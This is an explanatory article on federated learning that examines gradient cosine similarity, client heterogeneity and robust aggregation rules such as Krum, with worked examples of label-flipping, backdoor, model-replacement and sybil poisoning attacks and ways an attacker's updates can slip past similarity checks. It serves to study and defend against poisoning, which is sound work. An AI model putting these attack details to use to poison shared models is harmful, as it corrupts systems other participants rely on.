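# Gradient similarity as a check on participants in collaborative training

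## Collaborative training and what can go wrong with an update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate parties. The usual example is a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. The phone trains on what its owner types, and only a proposed change to the model, called an update, leaves the device. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, named the method. Each party is called a client, and a central server coordinates the clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes two common forms. In one, between 2 and 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks take part. In the other, a server draws 50 to 5,000 phones per round from a population of millions or billions. Some open networks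 have no server, and their members, called peers, exchange updates directly.

Because each client keeps its data private, only the client knows how it produced the update it sends. The client may have a bug, want to damage the model, or have done no training. One proposed remedy is to compare the clients' updates with one another and treat unusual agreement or disagreement as evidence about the senders.

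### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its weights. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the weights $w_t$. It selects some clients and sends them $w_t$. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples and sends back an update $\Delta_k$, a list as long as the model itself, with a proposed change for every weight. The server averages the updates and applies the result:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

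So if a client has 600 examples and all the clients in the round have 6,000 in total, its update gets a weight of one tenth. A formula that combines many updates into one step is called an aggregation rule, and the weighted average is the simplest.

The content of $\Delta_k$ depends on how much training the client does before it reports. In FedSGD, the simplest scheme, the client computes one gradient $g_k$, which lists how fast its error on its own data changes with each weight. Its update is a single step downhill, $\Delta_k = -\eta g_k$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In FedAvg, the client takes many small steps on its own copy of the model and reports only the total change, which saves communication. On a handwritten-digit task where all clients held similar data, McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy and 20 rounds of FedAvg.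 When most clients held only two kinds of digit, the gain was smaller, with FedSGD needing 483 rounds and FedAvg 229.

The total change after several local steps is not strictly a gradient, because the client computes every step after the first at weights that have already changed. Servers often use it as if it were one, in which case it is called a pseudo-gradient. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, found that several studies that say they use FedAvg in fact use pseudo-gradients. This matters for any comparison between clients, because they start each round from identical weights and, if their data differ, their weights move further apart with every extra local step.

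### What the server has to go on

After a round the server holds one update from each client and perhaps a claimed number of examples. It has none of the data. It cannot check the claimed number either, and Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, point out that a client can inflate it by copying its own dataset. They also assume that the server has no test data of its own. Older defences against bad training data rely on inspecting the data or controlling the machines that process it, and neither option exists here. What remains is the updates. (Even these may be out of reach, since some systems use cryptography so that the server learns only their sum.)

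A single update is hard to judge on its own. One client's data may cover only a small part of the task, so an honest update may not improve the model as a whole. Most clients also train on small random batches, so an honest client's updates vary from round to round. Researchers are therefore interested in comparing updates with each other, and two measures are common.

### Distance and angle

The Euclidean distance between updates $a$ and $b$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

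$$\lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Take a model with only two weights. One client sends (3, 4), meaning "raise the first weight by 3 and the second by 4". Another sends (4, 3). Both updates have length 5, so the cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the distance is √2, about 1.4. Here is how (3, 4) compares with some other updates:

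| Other update | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) | Euclidean distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| (40, 30), which is (4, 3) times ten | 0.96 | 45.2 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 7.1 |
| (−4, −3) | −0.96 | 9.9 |

Multiplying an update by ten moves it far from the original but doesn't change its direction. An honest client that takes one local step can do this by accident if its learning rate is ten times too high. Measured by distance, that client looks much worse than the one that sent (−4, −3), whose update would nearly undo the first client's work. Fung and colleagues prefer the cosine for this reason, and because an attacker can freely change the length of its update but weakens the attack if it changes the direction.

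Cosine similarity, however, ignores an update's length, which affects the average. With ten equally weighted clients, a client that multiplies its update by ten adds the full original update to the model instead of a tenth of it. Zhang and colleagues describe a known attack, model replacement, that scales updates this way. A check on angles therefore also needs a limit on length. Fung and colleagues exclude scaling attacks from their study, reasoning that other methods already detect oversized updates.

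### Clients with the same kind of data, and clients without

MNIST, a standard test set for small models, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. If the images are shuffled and divided equally among ten clients, each client gets about 6,000 images with roughly equal shares of every digit. The data are then IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients. If each client instead gets all the images of a single digit, the data are non-IID, or heterogeneous, and this is about as extreme a case as one can build. The client with the 1s could reach zero error on its own data by answering "1" to every image, and its updates pull the model toward doing so even though the client has followed its instructions exactly.

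McMahan and colleagues note that if examples are assigned to clients at random, the expected loss on any client's data equals the loss on all the data. Otherwise, a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss on all the data.

The sorted digits are a case of label skew, where clients hold the possible answers in different proportions. Label skew occurs naturally. Photographs of kangaroos, for example, come mostly from Australia and from zoos. A defence that copes with sorted digits has not been tested on other kinds of difference, as when people write the same letters with different slants or give different labels to the same thing. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* noted that most experiments with artificial splits used label skew, while real data probably mix several kinds. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still described skew in the inputs themselves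 as underexplored.

For settings between the two extremes, experimenters draw each client's mix of labels at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions. As its concentration parameter α grows large, all clients come to have the same mix, and as α approaches 0, each client ends up with a single class. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, tried eight values of α on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients holding 500 images each. In the most skewed settings, plain FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy even though every client was honest, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on the pooled data.

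A common choice is α = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues use it, and so does *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), a fine-tuning study that treats it as severe skew. But the meaning of α depends on the convention. The 2026 study applies α to each class separately, while Hsu and colleagues spread one α over all the classes. With ten classes, 0.5 in the first convention equals 5 in the second. The chance that two random images from one client share a class is 10% for IID data and 100% when each client has one class. With α = 0.5, it averages 25% in the first convention and 70% in the second, so "non-IID, α = 0.5" can mean a fairly mild skew or a strong one.

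### Four kinds of bad update

Theorists often treat all bad behaviour as one worst case, the Byzantine client, which may send anything. The name comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, a puzzle about reaching agreement when some participants are unreliable. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both faulty and malicious clients. Under the usual assumptions, given in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), up to *f* of the *n* clients are Byzantine. They may collude and adapt to what they have observed, but they cannot impersonate honest clients or tamper with their messages. This definition is a good basis for proofs, but in practice it covers four rather different situations.

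A faulty client sends bad updates by accident, because its preprocessing code has a bug, its labels are noisy, or its connection corrupts what it sends. If a bug shifts every label by one, the resulting update is the same as if a saboteur had shifted the labels on purpose, so comparing updates cannot show whether the error was deliberate.

In untargeted poisoning, the client tries to make the model perform badly on everything. Crude methods take little effort. The client can send random noise, or compute an honest gradient and reverse its sign so that the update pushes the model toward higher loss.

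Targeted poisoning leaves the model working normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. The attacker might relabel one class as another, or plant a backdoor, such as a small mark that makes the model classify any green car as a bird. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. The attacker can run the training program correctly on bad data, or write the harmful update directly.

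A free-riding client sends a plausible update without training and still receives the finished model or a reward. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues class this as exploitative rather than malicious. The free-rider has an incentive to make its update look ordinary, whereas a crude saboteur's update has to be unusual to do damage.

### One party, several identities

Averaging gives each client some influence over the model, so a party has an incentive to join as several clients, known as sybils. Sybils do not by themselves poison a model, but they multiply the effect of whatever else the party does. They also undermine any defence that relies on a known upper bound on *f*. Fung and colleagues argue in their later paper, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, that such a bound means little if an attacker can register as many clients as it likes.

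Their 2018 paper opens with an experiment on the sorted digits. Ten honest clients, each holding images of one digit from MNIST, together trained a softmax classifier, a simple model that computes a score for each digit from the pixels and turns the scores into probabilities. Training ran for 3,000 rounds, and in each round every client took one step on 50 of its images. The experimenters then added one malicious client, and after that two, which held images of 1s labeled as 7s.

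| | No sybils | One sybil | Two sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Attack success (1s classified as 7s) | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |

Two of the twelve clients made the model unable to recognize one digit. A test on only the other nine digits would have shown a 1.4-point drop in accuracy.

The reason is that the sybils did not have to outvote ten clients. Nine of the ten had no images of 1s and so had little influence on how the model classifies them. The contest was between the one honest holder of that digit and the sybils, and every client counted equally. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to "1" when it sees a 1. The honest holder's step raises the score for "1" in proportion to $1-p$, the amount by which the model falls short. Each sybil's step lowers that score in proportion to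 $p$. With $s$ sybils the two pulls balance when $1-p = sp$, so $p = 1/(1+s)$. One sybil gives an even split, and small differences between images then decide each case, which fits the mixed result of 60.7% and 35.9%. Two sybils leave "1" with a third of the probability and "7" with two thirds. The classifier always answers with the most probable digit, so a two-to-one advantage in training becomes almost total failure in use. (This ignores the slight influence of the other nine clients, so the match is only rough.)

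The sybils would have had the same advantage if the data had not been sorted by digit. With random mixes, each honest client's batch of 50 would have contained about five 1s, or about fifty across all ten clients, which is the number the single holder supplied. The scale of the system matters more. With thousands of phones in a round, an attacker needs enough sybils to match all the honest examples of its chosen class. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* similarly notes that one hostile client may be negligible among phones but very powerful among a few organisations.

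Sorting does change how similar the updates are to one another. The honest holder of the 1s sends updates unlike anyone else's, while the two sybils send updates that resemble each other because they train on the same mislabelled digit. This resemblance makes Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours, more likely to select a sybil's update, whereas FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues propose, penalises the sybils for it.

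## Why similar data produces similar gradients

Making sense of Krum or FoolsGold requires some idea of how similar honest updates are to begin with. A short calculation gives an estimate for FedSGD, but it becomes more complicated when participants take several local steps.

### A gradient as the sum of three parts

Write client $i$'s gradient as

$$g_i = \mu + h_i + e_i .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gradient over all honest clients, so they all have it in common. $h_i$ is the difference between client $i$'s true gradient, computed on all of its data, and $\mu$. $e_i$ is the error from using a random batch of $b$ examples instead. Let $m$ be the squared length of $\mu$, $\zeta^2$ (heterogeneity) the average squared length of $h_i$, and $\sigma^2$ (gradient noise) the average squared error of one example's gradient. Averaging $b$ independent errors divides their variance by $b$, so the average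 squared length of $e_i$ is $\sigma^2/b$.

The inner product of two clients' gradients expands into nine smaller products. One of them, $\mu$ with itself, equals $m$. The other eight average out to zero if the batch errors and the client-specific parts are independent, because each vector is as likely to point with another as against it. By the same reasoning the squared length of one gradient averages $m + \zeta^2 + \sigma^2/b$. Dividing one by the other gives

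$$\mathbb{E}\,[\cos(g_i,g_j)] \;\approx\; \frac{m}{m+\zeta^2+\sigma^2/b}.$$

The relation is approximate because the left-hand side is the average of a ratio and the right-hand side is a ratio of averages. The difference is small in a model with very many weights, because random errors in a million coordinates largely cancel and the length of a gradient hardly changes from one batch to the next.

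The independence assumption fails more easily. Clients that hold copies of the same examples have correlated errors. The client-specific parts can also never be fully independent, because they are deviations from an average and so add up to zero. Among $n$ clients with different data, the average inner product of two such parts is therefore $-\zeta^2/(n-1)$, which is negligible for thousands of phones but matters for ten hospitals.

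### What a larger batch can fix

Suppose $m = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 100$, so the error in a single example's gradient is about ten times as long as the part all clients share. The table gives the expected cosine between two honest clients, first when all clients hold the same kind of data and then when $\zeta^2 = 4$.

| Batch size | Expected cosine, $\zeta^2 = 0$ | Expected cosine, $\zeta^2 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
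| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

With identical kinds of data, a large enough batch brings the cosine arbitrarily close to 1. With $\zeta^2 = 4$, the cosine levels off at 1/5 however large the batch, because a larger batch reduces sampling noise but not the real differences between clients' gradients. With only ten clients, the correction for deviations that sum to zero lowers the 0.20 at batch 1,000 to 0.11. At batch 10 the two columns are nearly the same, so a server that sees small-batch gradients learns very little about whether its clients' data differ.

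Having little data limits gradient similarity even between IID clients. A client with 500 examples doesn't get a more accurate gradient by using each one twice in a batch of 1,000. Its best gradient still has a squared error of 100/500 = 0.2 relative to the distribution its data came from, so the cosine between two such clients cannot exceed about 0.83 on average.

### How large a cosine chance can produce

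A cosine of 0.09 can indicate a relationship between two vectors with many dimensions, though it would not in two or three dimensions. Suppose two unrelated unit vectors point in random directions in $d$ dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other. That vector's $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine of unrelated vectors therefore has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$.

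For a model with a million weights, the cosine similarity between random directions has a spread of 0.001, and the 0.09 similarity between two honest clients with tiny batches is ninety times that. Their gradients are almost perpendicular but still clearly related. The softmax classifier for handwritten digits has 7,850 weights, so the spread is about 0.011, and 0.09 is still well outside it.

This baseline assumes that the noise spreads evenly over all directions, but in real gradients it may not. The spread of the cosine between two pure-noise vectors depends on the number of directions in which the noise varies substantially. If half of the noise variance falls evenly on ten of the million directions, the spread is about 0.16 instead of 0.001, and a cosine of 0.09 is well within the range expected by chance.

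There is some evidence that this number can be much smaller than the number of weights. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a 178-million-parameter language model in parallel and averaged their updates. They split each weight matrix's averaged update into separate directions and reduced every strength above the mean to the mean. This improved the validation loss from 2.950 to 2.894, close to the 2.889 they got by making all the strengths equal, so a few strong directions had been dominating the updates. This result is about the averaged update, not the noise alone. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) directly studies the covariance of updates from copies of a model that train separately between exchanges. It finds that Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strengths within each step, gives an even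 covariance only under strong symmetry assumptions. To estimate how much similarity arises by chance in its own system, a server should measure the spread on clients it trusts, because $1/\sqrt{d}$ may be far too small.

### Cosines that sort clients by their data

The formula above averages over pairs of clients with different data. If the clients fall into $k$ equally large groups, and all members of a group hold the same kind of data, two members of one group also share their client-specific part. Their inner product rises from $m$ to $m+\zeta^2$. For clients from different groups it averages $m - \zeta^2/(k-1)$. This gives

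$$\cos_{\text{same}} \approx \frac{m+\zeta^2}{m+\zeta^2+\sigma^2/b}, \qquad \cos_{\text{different}} \approx \frac{m-\zeta^2/(k-1)}{m+\zeta^2+\sigma^2/b}.$$

Early in training, $m$ is large and the two values are close together. Training shrinks $m$, and at a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero, only the differences remain. With two groups and no batch noise, the cosine is then exactly 1 within a group and −1 across groups.

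Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019) proved this two-group result in *Clustered Federated Learning* and used it to sort clients into groups, training a separate model for each. Once training on the pooled objective has settled, the two groups' weighted gradients sum to zero, so if they are non-zero they must point in opposite directions. They also derived a worst-case version for noisy gradients, where $\gamma$ is the length of the error in a client's gradient divided by the length of its group's true gradient. With two groups, the cosine is at least $1-2\gamma^2$ within a group and at most $2\gamma^2-1$ across groups, so the sorting is guaranteed to be correct when $\gamma$ is below about 0.71.

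In the worst case, the errors of two clients point in exactly the wrong directions. But independent errors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, which makes the cosine within a group about $1/(1+\gamma^2)$. For $\gamma = 0.5$ that is 0.8, compared with the 0.5 guaranteed in the worst case. This fits Sattler and colleagues' simulation with random vectors in only 100 dimensions, where the sorting was right almost every time, even with more than ten groups and errors longer than the true gradients.

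Sattler and colleagues tested this on real networks that are small by today's standards, but the test is still a clean one. They gave 20 clients random, equal shares of MNIST or CIFAR-10, divided the clients into four groups, and swapped two labels in each group. In one group, for instance, every 1 became a 7 and every 7 a 1. All clients therefore held the same kinds of images in about the same proportions and differed only in how some of them were labeled. After 50 rounds, the lowest cosine within a group exceeded the highest cosine across the best split into two sets, with as few as 20 examples per client on MNIST and about 500 on CIFAR-10. In a second run, with 100 examples per client on MNIST and 1,500 on CIFAR-10, this took only about ten rounds of training.

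The method also worked on text. Sattler and colleagues divided a corpus of 120,000 news articles among 20 clients so that each had articles on only one topic: world news, sports, business, or science and technology. The clients then trained a small next-word predictor together. Sorting the clients by cosine similarity recovered the four topics after three splits.

### Measurements on language models

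The clearest early measurement on larger language models comes from *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which describes a method for training one model on several poorly connected computing clusters. Each cluster, or worker, trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the workers then average their pseudo-gradients. *DiLoCo* used eight workers and C4, a corpus of web text. For the IID case, it split the text at random. For the non-IID case, it grouped the text by clustering a pretrained model's internal features and gave each worker one group.

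The workers' pseudo-gradients were much more similar on the random shards, and the similarity hardly varied from pair to pair. On the sorted shards the similarity was lower and varied a lot. It dropped further when the same corpus was cut into eight groups instead of four, as expected if finer groups differ more from one another. Douillard and colleagues also report that on the sorted shards the length of the averaged update fell as one over the square root of the number of workers. If $n$ updates of equal length $L$ have an average cosine of $\rho$, their mean has length $L\sqrt{(1+(n-1)\rho)/n}$, which follows this pattern only if $\rho$ is close to zero. So workers that trained honestly on different kinds of text were sending nearly perpendicular updates, yet the final model was about as good as with random shards.

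*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports even lower cosines, for models from 35 million to 4 billion parameters. The similarity between replicas started at about 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of training, and ended at about −0.1. It was lower for larger models. For a billion weights the simple chance baseline is about 0.00003, so 0.1 and −0.1 are probably both real effects, but a server checking for clear agreement between honest workers would not have found it for nearly the whole run.

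The negative values are odd because, if replicas start from the same weights and draw independent batches from the same distribution, the expected inner product of their updates is the squared length of the expected update, which cannot be negative. So one of those conditions must have failed. In this method, workers exchange different parts of the model at different times, so they never start a round from identical weights. Each DiLoCo worker also keeps its own optimizer state, a running record of its past gradients. Either could make a replica's updates differ persistently from the others'. With two replicas, the correction for deviations that sum to zero is at its largest, and the cosine turns negative as soon as $\zeta^2$ exceeds $m$. Late in training, $m$ is small, so even a small $\zeta^2$ is enough.

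*Mitigating Non-IID Drift in Zeroth-Order Federated LLM Fine-Tuning with Transferable Sparsity* (2025) compares each client's gradient with the language model's gradient on its pre-training data, using a score that depends on both the angle between them and their lengths. The paper hypothesizes that the angle is close to 90 degrees and that differences in the score come from the lengths. Over a series of local fine-tuning steps, the gradient lengths of IID clients fluctuated, while those of clients with extremely skewed data shrank toward zero. This is probably because a client with a very narrow dataset soon fits it, as a client with examples of only one digit does. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would miss this shrinkage.

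### Training stage

The cosine between two honest clients' gradients can change greatly over a training run even if neither client changes its behavior. The table below varies only $m$, keeping the batch size at 1,000 and $\sigma^2$ at 100 as before. The value of $m$ is large at the start, when every client's data lead to the same crude corrections, and small near the end.

| Squared length of the shared part, $m$ | Expected cosine, $\zeta^2 = 0$ | Expected cosine, $\zeta^2 = 4$ |
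|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

A fixed threshold of, say, 0.5 would accept everyone in the top row and reject everyone in the bottom row.

Heterogeneity need not stay constant either. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) uses a standard assumption, which in the notation above is $\zeta^2 \le G^2 + B^2 m$, so clients may differ by a fixed amount $G^2$ plus an amount proportional to the size of the shared gradient. With $G^2 = B^2 = 1$ and no batch noise, the expected cosine is at least about 0.50 when $m = 100$, but this lower bound falls to 0.01 when $m = 0.01$. Proportional differences therefore keep cosines below 1 early in training, and fixed differences dominate near the end.

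DiLoCo partly contradicts the simple explanation. With random shards, the similarity between workers increased toward the end of training, as the learning rate approached zero. With sorted shards, only the variability of the similarity increased. Smaller steps may let the workers stop oscillating and settle on the same direction, but Douillard and colleagues did not test that. For the sorted shards, they suggest that each worker fell into a different nearby minimum of the loss.

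### Number of local steps

If a client takes $H$ local steps and its gradient changes little along the way, the shared part and the client-specific part both add up $H$ times. Independent batch errors partly cancel. The expected cosine becomes

$$\frac{m}{m+\zeta^2+\sigma^2/(bH)},$$

which is what a batch $H$ times as large would have given. A hundred steps with batches of 10 raise the cosine from 0.09 to 0.91 for clients with the same kind of data, and from 0.07 to 0.20 for clients with $\zeta^2 = 4$. Several experiments agree in direction. Sattler and colleagues found that changes in weights after three passes over the local data separated the groups better than gradients did, with fewer examples and earlier in training. *FedDAG* (2026), which also groups clients by similarity, has each client train alone first, because two rounds of ten local steps made the similarities between clients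 easier to tell apart. In the DiLoCo experiments, too, similarity rose as the number of steps went from 250 to 1,000.

The errors are not independent, though, because an unlucky first batch moves the weights, and the client computes its next gradient at the moved weights. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* writes the covariance of the total update as the sum of the covariances of the single steps plus a cross term for every pair of steps. If the errors of any two steps have a correlation of 0.1, the cross terms lower the cosine for a hundred steps with batches of 10 from 0.91 to 0.48.

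More local steps also let the copies of the model drift apart. Horoi and colleagues found that going from 30 steps between exchanges to 240 worsened DiLoCo's validation loss from 2.950 to 3.008, which they attribute to replicas diverging further before averaging. The distance between updates can grow even as their cosine similarity rises. For example, the updates (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are 1 apart and have a cosine of 0.6, while (10, 3) and (10, −3) are 6 apart and have a cosine of 0.83. Even when replicas' updates are similar, their average can differ from the update that fully synchronised training would have produced.

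The training rule also affects how similar clients' gradients are. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, penalises a client for moving far from the server's weights. Röder, Babu and Schleif (2026) warn in *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* that a strong penalty would suppress the differences in direction that let a server group clients.

### Choice of layer

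A cosine similarity over the whole model mixes layers that respond to different things. In the Streaming DiLoCo measurements, the first transformer layer had much higher similarity between replicas than the other layers at every model size. *FedSAP* (2026), a method for image models, compares only the gradients of the first convolutional layer, which responds to texture, background, colour and brush strokes. This comparison is useful when clients' images differ in appearance, such as photographs and sketches. According to the paper, it can fail when the images differ mainly in meaning. FedSAP regroups its clients only every so often, partly because early gradients are noisy.

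The last layer reveals the mix of labels in a client's data. Sattler and colleagues mention that its bias terms, one number added to the score of each class, typically carry this information. In a softmax classifier, the gradient for a class's bias is the average probability the model gives that class minus the share of the client's examples with that label. An untrained model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so a client that holds only 1s gets −0.9 for the digit 1 and +0.1 for each of the others. On these ten numbers, two clients with the same digit have a cosine of exactly 1, and two clients with different digits have a cosine of −1/9, or about −0.11. The group formula gives the same value for ten groups with $m = 0$.

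Comparing only the gradients of the biases separates label mixes more sharply, but it also produces more accidental agreement because there are so few coordinates. The cosine similarity between unrelated vectors of ten numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a value of 0.5 on the biases alone is weak evidence that two participants have similar data.

### Summing over rounds

A server that sees the same clients repeatedly can add up each client's updates before comparing them, as FoolsGold does (on the output layer, where it can). The arithmetic is the same as for local steps. Shared and client-specific parts accumulate, and independent batch errors cancel. For $m = 1$, $\zeta^2 = 4$, $\sigma^2 = 100$ and batches of 10, and with enough groups that the correction for their number is negligible:

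| Rounds summed | Same kind of data | Different kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The gap between the two columns triples, a large gain for very little work. This gain depends on the client-specific part pointing in the same direction each round. That becomes less true as the weights change, and old updates were computed for earlier versions of the model. When the clients are phones, there may also be no history to sum, since the same phone rarely takes part twice.

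### Similar gradients from different data

A check on participants requires reasoning from gradients back to data, and this inference is much weaker than the one from data to gradients described so far.

A gradient is an average over examples, and many datasets have the same average. Take a model with one weight $w$ that predicts $y$ as $wx$, trained on half the squared error, so that one example contributes $x(wx-y)$ to the gradient. One client's examples all have $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. The other client's examples also have $x = 1$, but half have $y = 1$ and half have $y = 3$. Computed on all of its data, each client's gradient is $w-2$ for every $w$. The two datasets have no example in common, but comparing these gradients cannot distinguish them in any round. In linear regression with any number of weights, the gradient depends on the data only through the averages of $xx^{\top}$ and $xy$,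 so datasets that share both averages produce the same gradient.

Bias gradients can also match when the data differ. On an untrained softmax classifier, a client whose examples are all labeled 1 gets the same bias gradient whether the images are real 1s, mislabeled 7s, or blank squares. Early in training, gradients for the whole model also share a large component, so even clients with very different data produce gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

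Clients whose data is similar overall can also appear to share something more specific. Röder and colleagues wanted a server to discover which organisations were facing the same cyberattack campaign without seeing their network traffic. They split the traffic of 13 botnets among ten clients, each with fragments of three to five campaigns, and had every client add a second training pass intended to align the updates of clients that faced the same campaign. The server then grouped clients by the cosine of their updates. Campaign groups emerged, but mainly because the clients' mixes of data already differed, and Röder and colleagues leave the design of a pass that improves on this as an open problem. A high cosine in this experiment was much stronger evidence that two clients had similar traffic overall than that they shared any particular attack.

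Low cosine similarity is ambiguous too, since it can mean that two clients' data conflict or merely that they differ. Sattler and colleagues compared a pair of clients with swapped labels, whose data no single model can fit, with a pair in which one client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. One model can fit the second pair's data. Over 1,000 rounds, the updates of the pair with different digits shrank toward zero, while the largest update of the pair with swapped labels stopped shrinking and even grew. Their method therefore checks the length of the updates before it separates clients.

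## Treating agreement as a sign of honesty

A server can learn only a little about a client's data from its update, but it has a narrower decision to make, which is what to put into the model. The oldest family of checks trusts the updates that agree with one another. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Most clients are honest.
2. Honest updates lie close together.
3. Harmful updates lie apart from the honest ones.
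4. So the server should keep the updates that have many close neighbours.

The server cannot confirm the first premise, that most participants are honest, by comparing updates, because a majority of attackers would look like the consensus. The second, that honest participants send similar gradients, holds when gradient noise and heterogeneity are small compared with the part of the gradient that all clients share. The third, that attackers' gradients look different, depends on the attacker, who may choose to send updates close to the honest ones.

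The methods below differ in which of these premises they need. Krum needs the first two, but its proof avoids the third by limiting the damage that a harmful update can do if it is close to honest ones. FLAME also needs an honest majority, and adds two steps to handle harmful updates that the comparison misses. FLTrust does not need an honest majority and relies instead on a small dataset that the server collects.

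### From the average to Krum

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that one Byzantine client that knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector it chooses. Suppose five honest clients train a model with two weights and send (4, 4), (3, 4), (5, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 5), whose average is (4, 4). If a sixth client sends (−44, −44), the average of all six becomes (−4, −4), the exact opposite of the honest average.

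An obvious repair, using the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, works against one attacker but not two. The server won't pick the first attacker's update, (−44, −44), because it is far from all the others. But a second attacker can send (−4, −4), the average that the first attacker's extreme update has pulled away from the honest clients. The average of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks the second attacker's update.

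Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, ignores the distant updates. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, and gives each update $g_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to $g_i$. It then applies the one update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With seven clients and $f = 2$, each score adds up three distances:

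| Update | Sender | Total squared distance to all others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | honest | 4,740 | 3 |
| (3, 4) and (4, 3) | honest | 4,635 each | 5 each |
| (5, 4) and (4, 5) | honest | 4,859 each | 5 each |
| (−4, −4) | attacker | 3,844 | 354 |
| (−44, −44) | attacker | 26,244 | 12,226 |

The naive rule picks (−4, −4), and Krum picks (4, 4).

Krum's original proof requires $n > 2f+2$, so seven clients is the minimum for two attackers. The honest majority matters because Krum scores each update by its distances to its three nearest neighbours. Only one of an attacker's three neighbours can come from the other attacker, so at least two of the distances are to honest updates. If four of the seven clients were attackers and sent identical updates, each would have three neighbours at distance zero, and Krum would always choose the attackers' update.

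The server has to compare every pair of updates over every weight. For 100 clients that means computing 4,950 distances per round, and the work grows with the square of the number of clients.

### What Krum's guarantee promises

Krum guarantees only that the update the server chooses will, on average, point roughly downhill. The server may not identify the attackers, and the update it chooses may come from one of them.

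The proof is easiest to follow when the server picks an attacker's update. That update's score must be no higher than any honest client's. Each honest client's update has $f+1$ non-neighbours, and at most $f$ clients are Byzantine, so at least one non-neighbour is honest. All of the update's neighbours, including any from attackers, are at least as close to it as that honest non-neighbour, which limits the honest client's score. The chosen update can therefore be far from the honest ones only if the honest ones are far from one another.

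Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose average is the true gradient. That is the IID case, with $\zeta^2 = 0$. In the same notation as before, their guarantee holds when

$$\eta^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{b} < m, \qquad \eta^2 = 2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right).$$

For seven clients with two attackers, $\eta^2 = 54$. With the values from the previous section, $\sigma^2 = 100$ and $m = 1$, each client needs a batch of more than 5,400 examples. For 100 clients with 20 attackers, $\eta^2$ is about 1,300 and the batch must exceed 130,000, more data than most clients have. The condition gets harder to meet as training succeeds, because $m$ shrinks. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise. Inside that region, attackers can use the noise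 to influence which gradient is selected.

Later analyses are much less pessimistic. *Fixing by Mixing (2023)* studies a slightly adapted Krum that discards $f$ updates from each score instead of $f+1$. It measures robustness by a coefficient $\kappa$: the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates is at most $\kappa$ times the honest updates' average squared distance from that average. For the adapted Krum,

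$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right).$$

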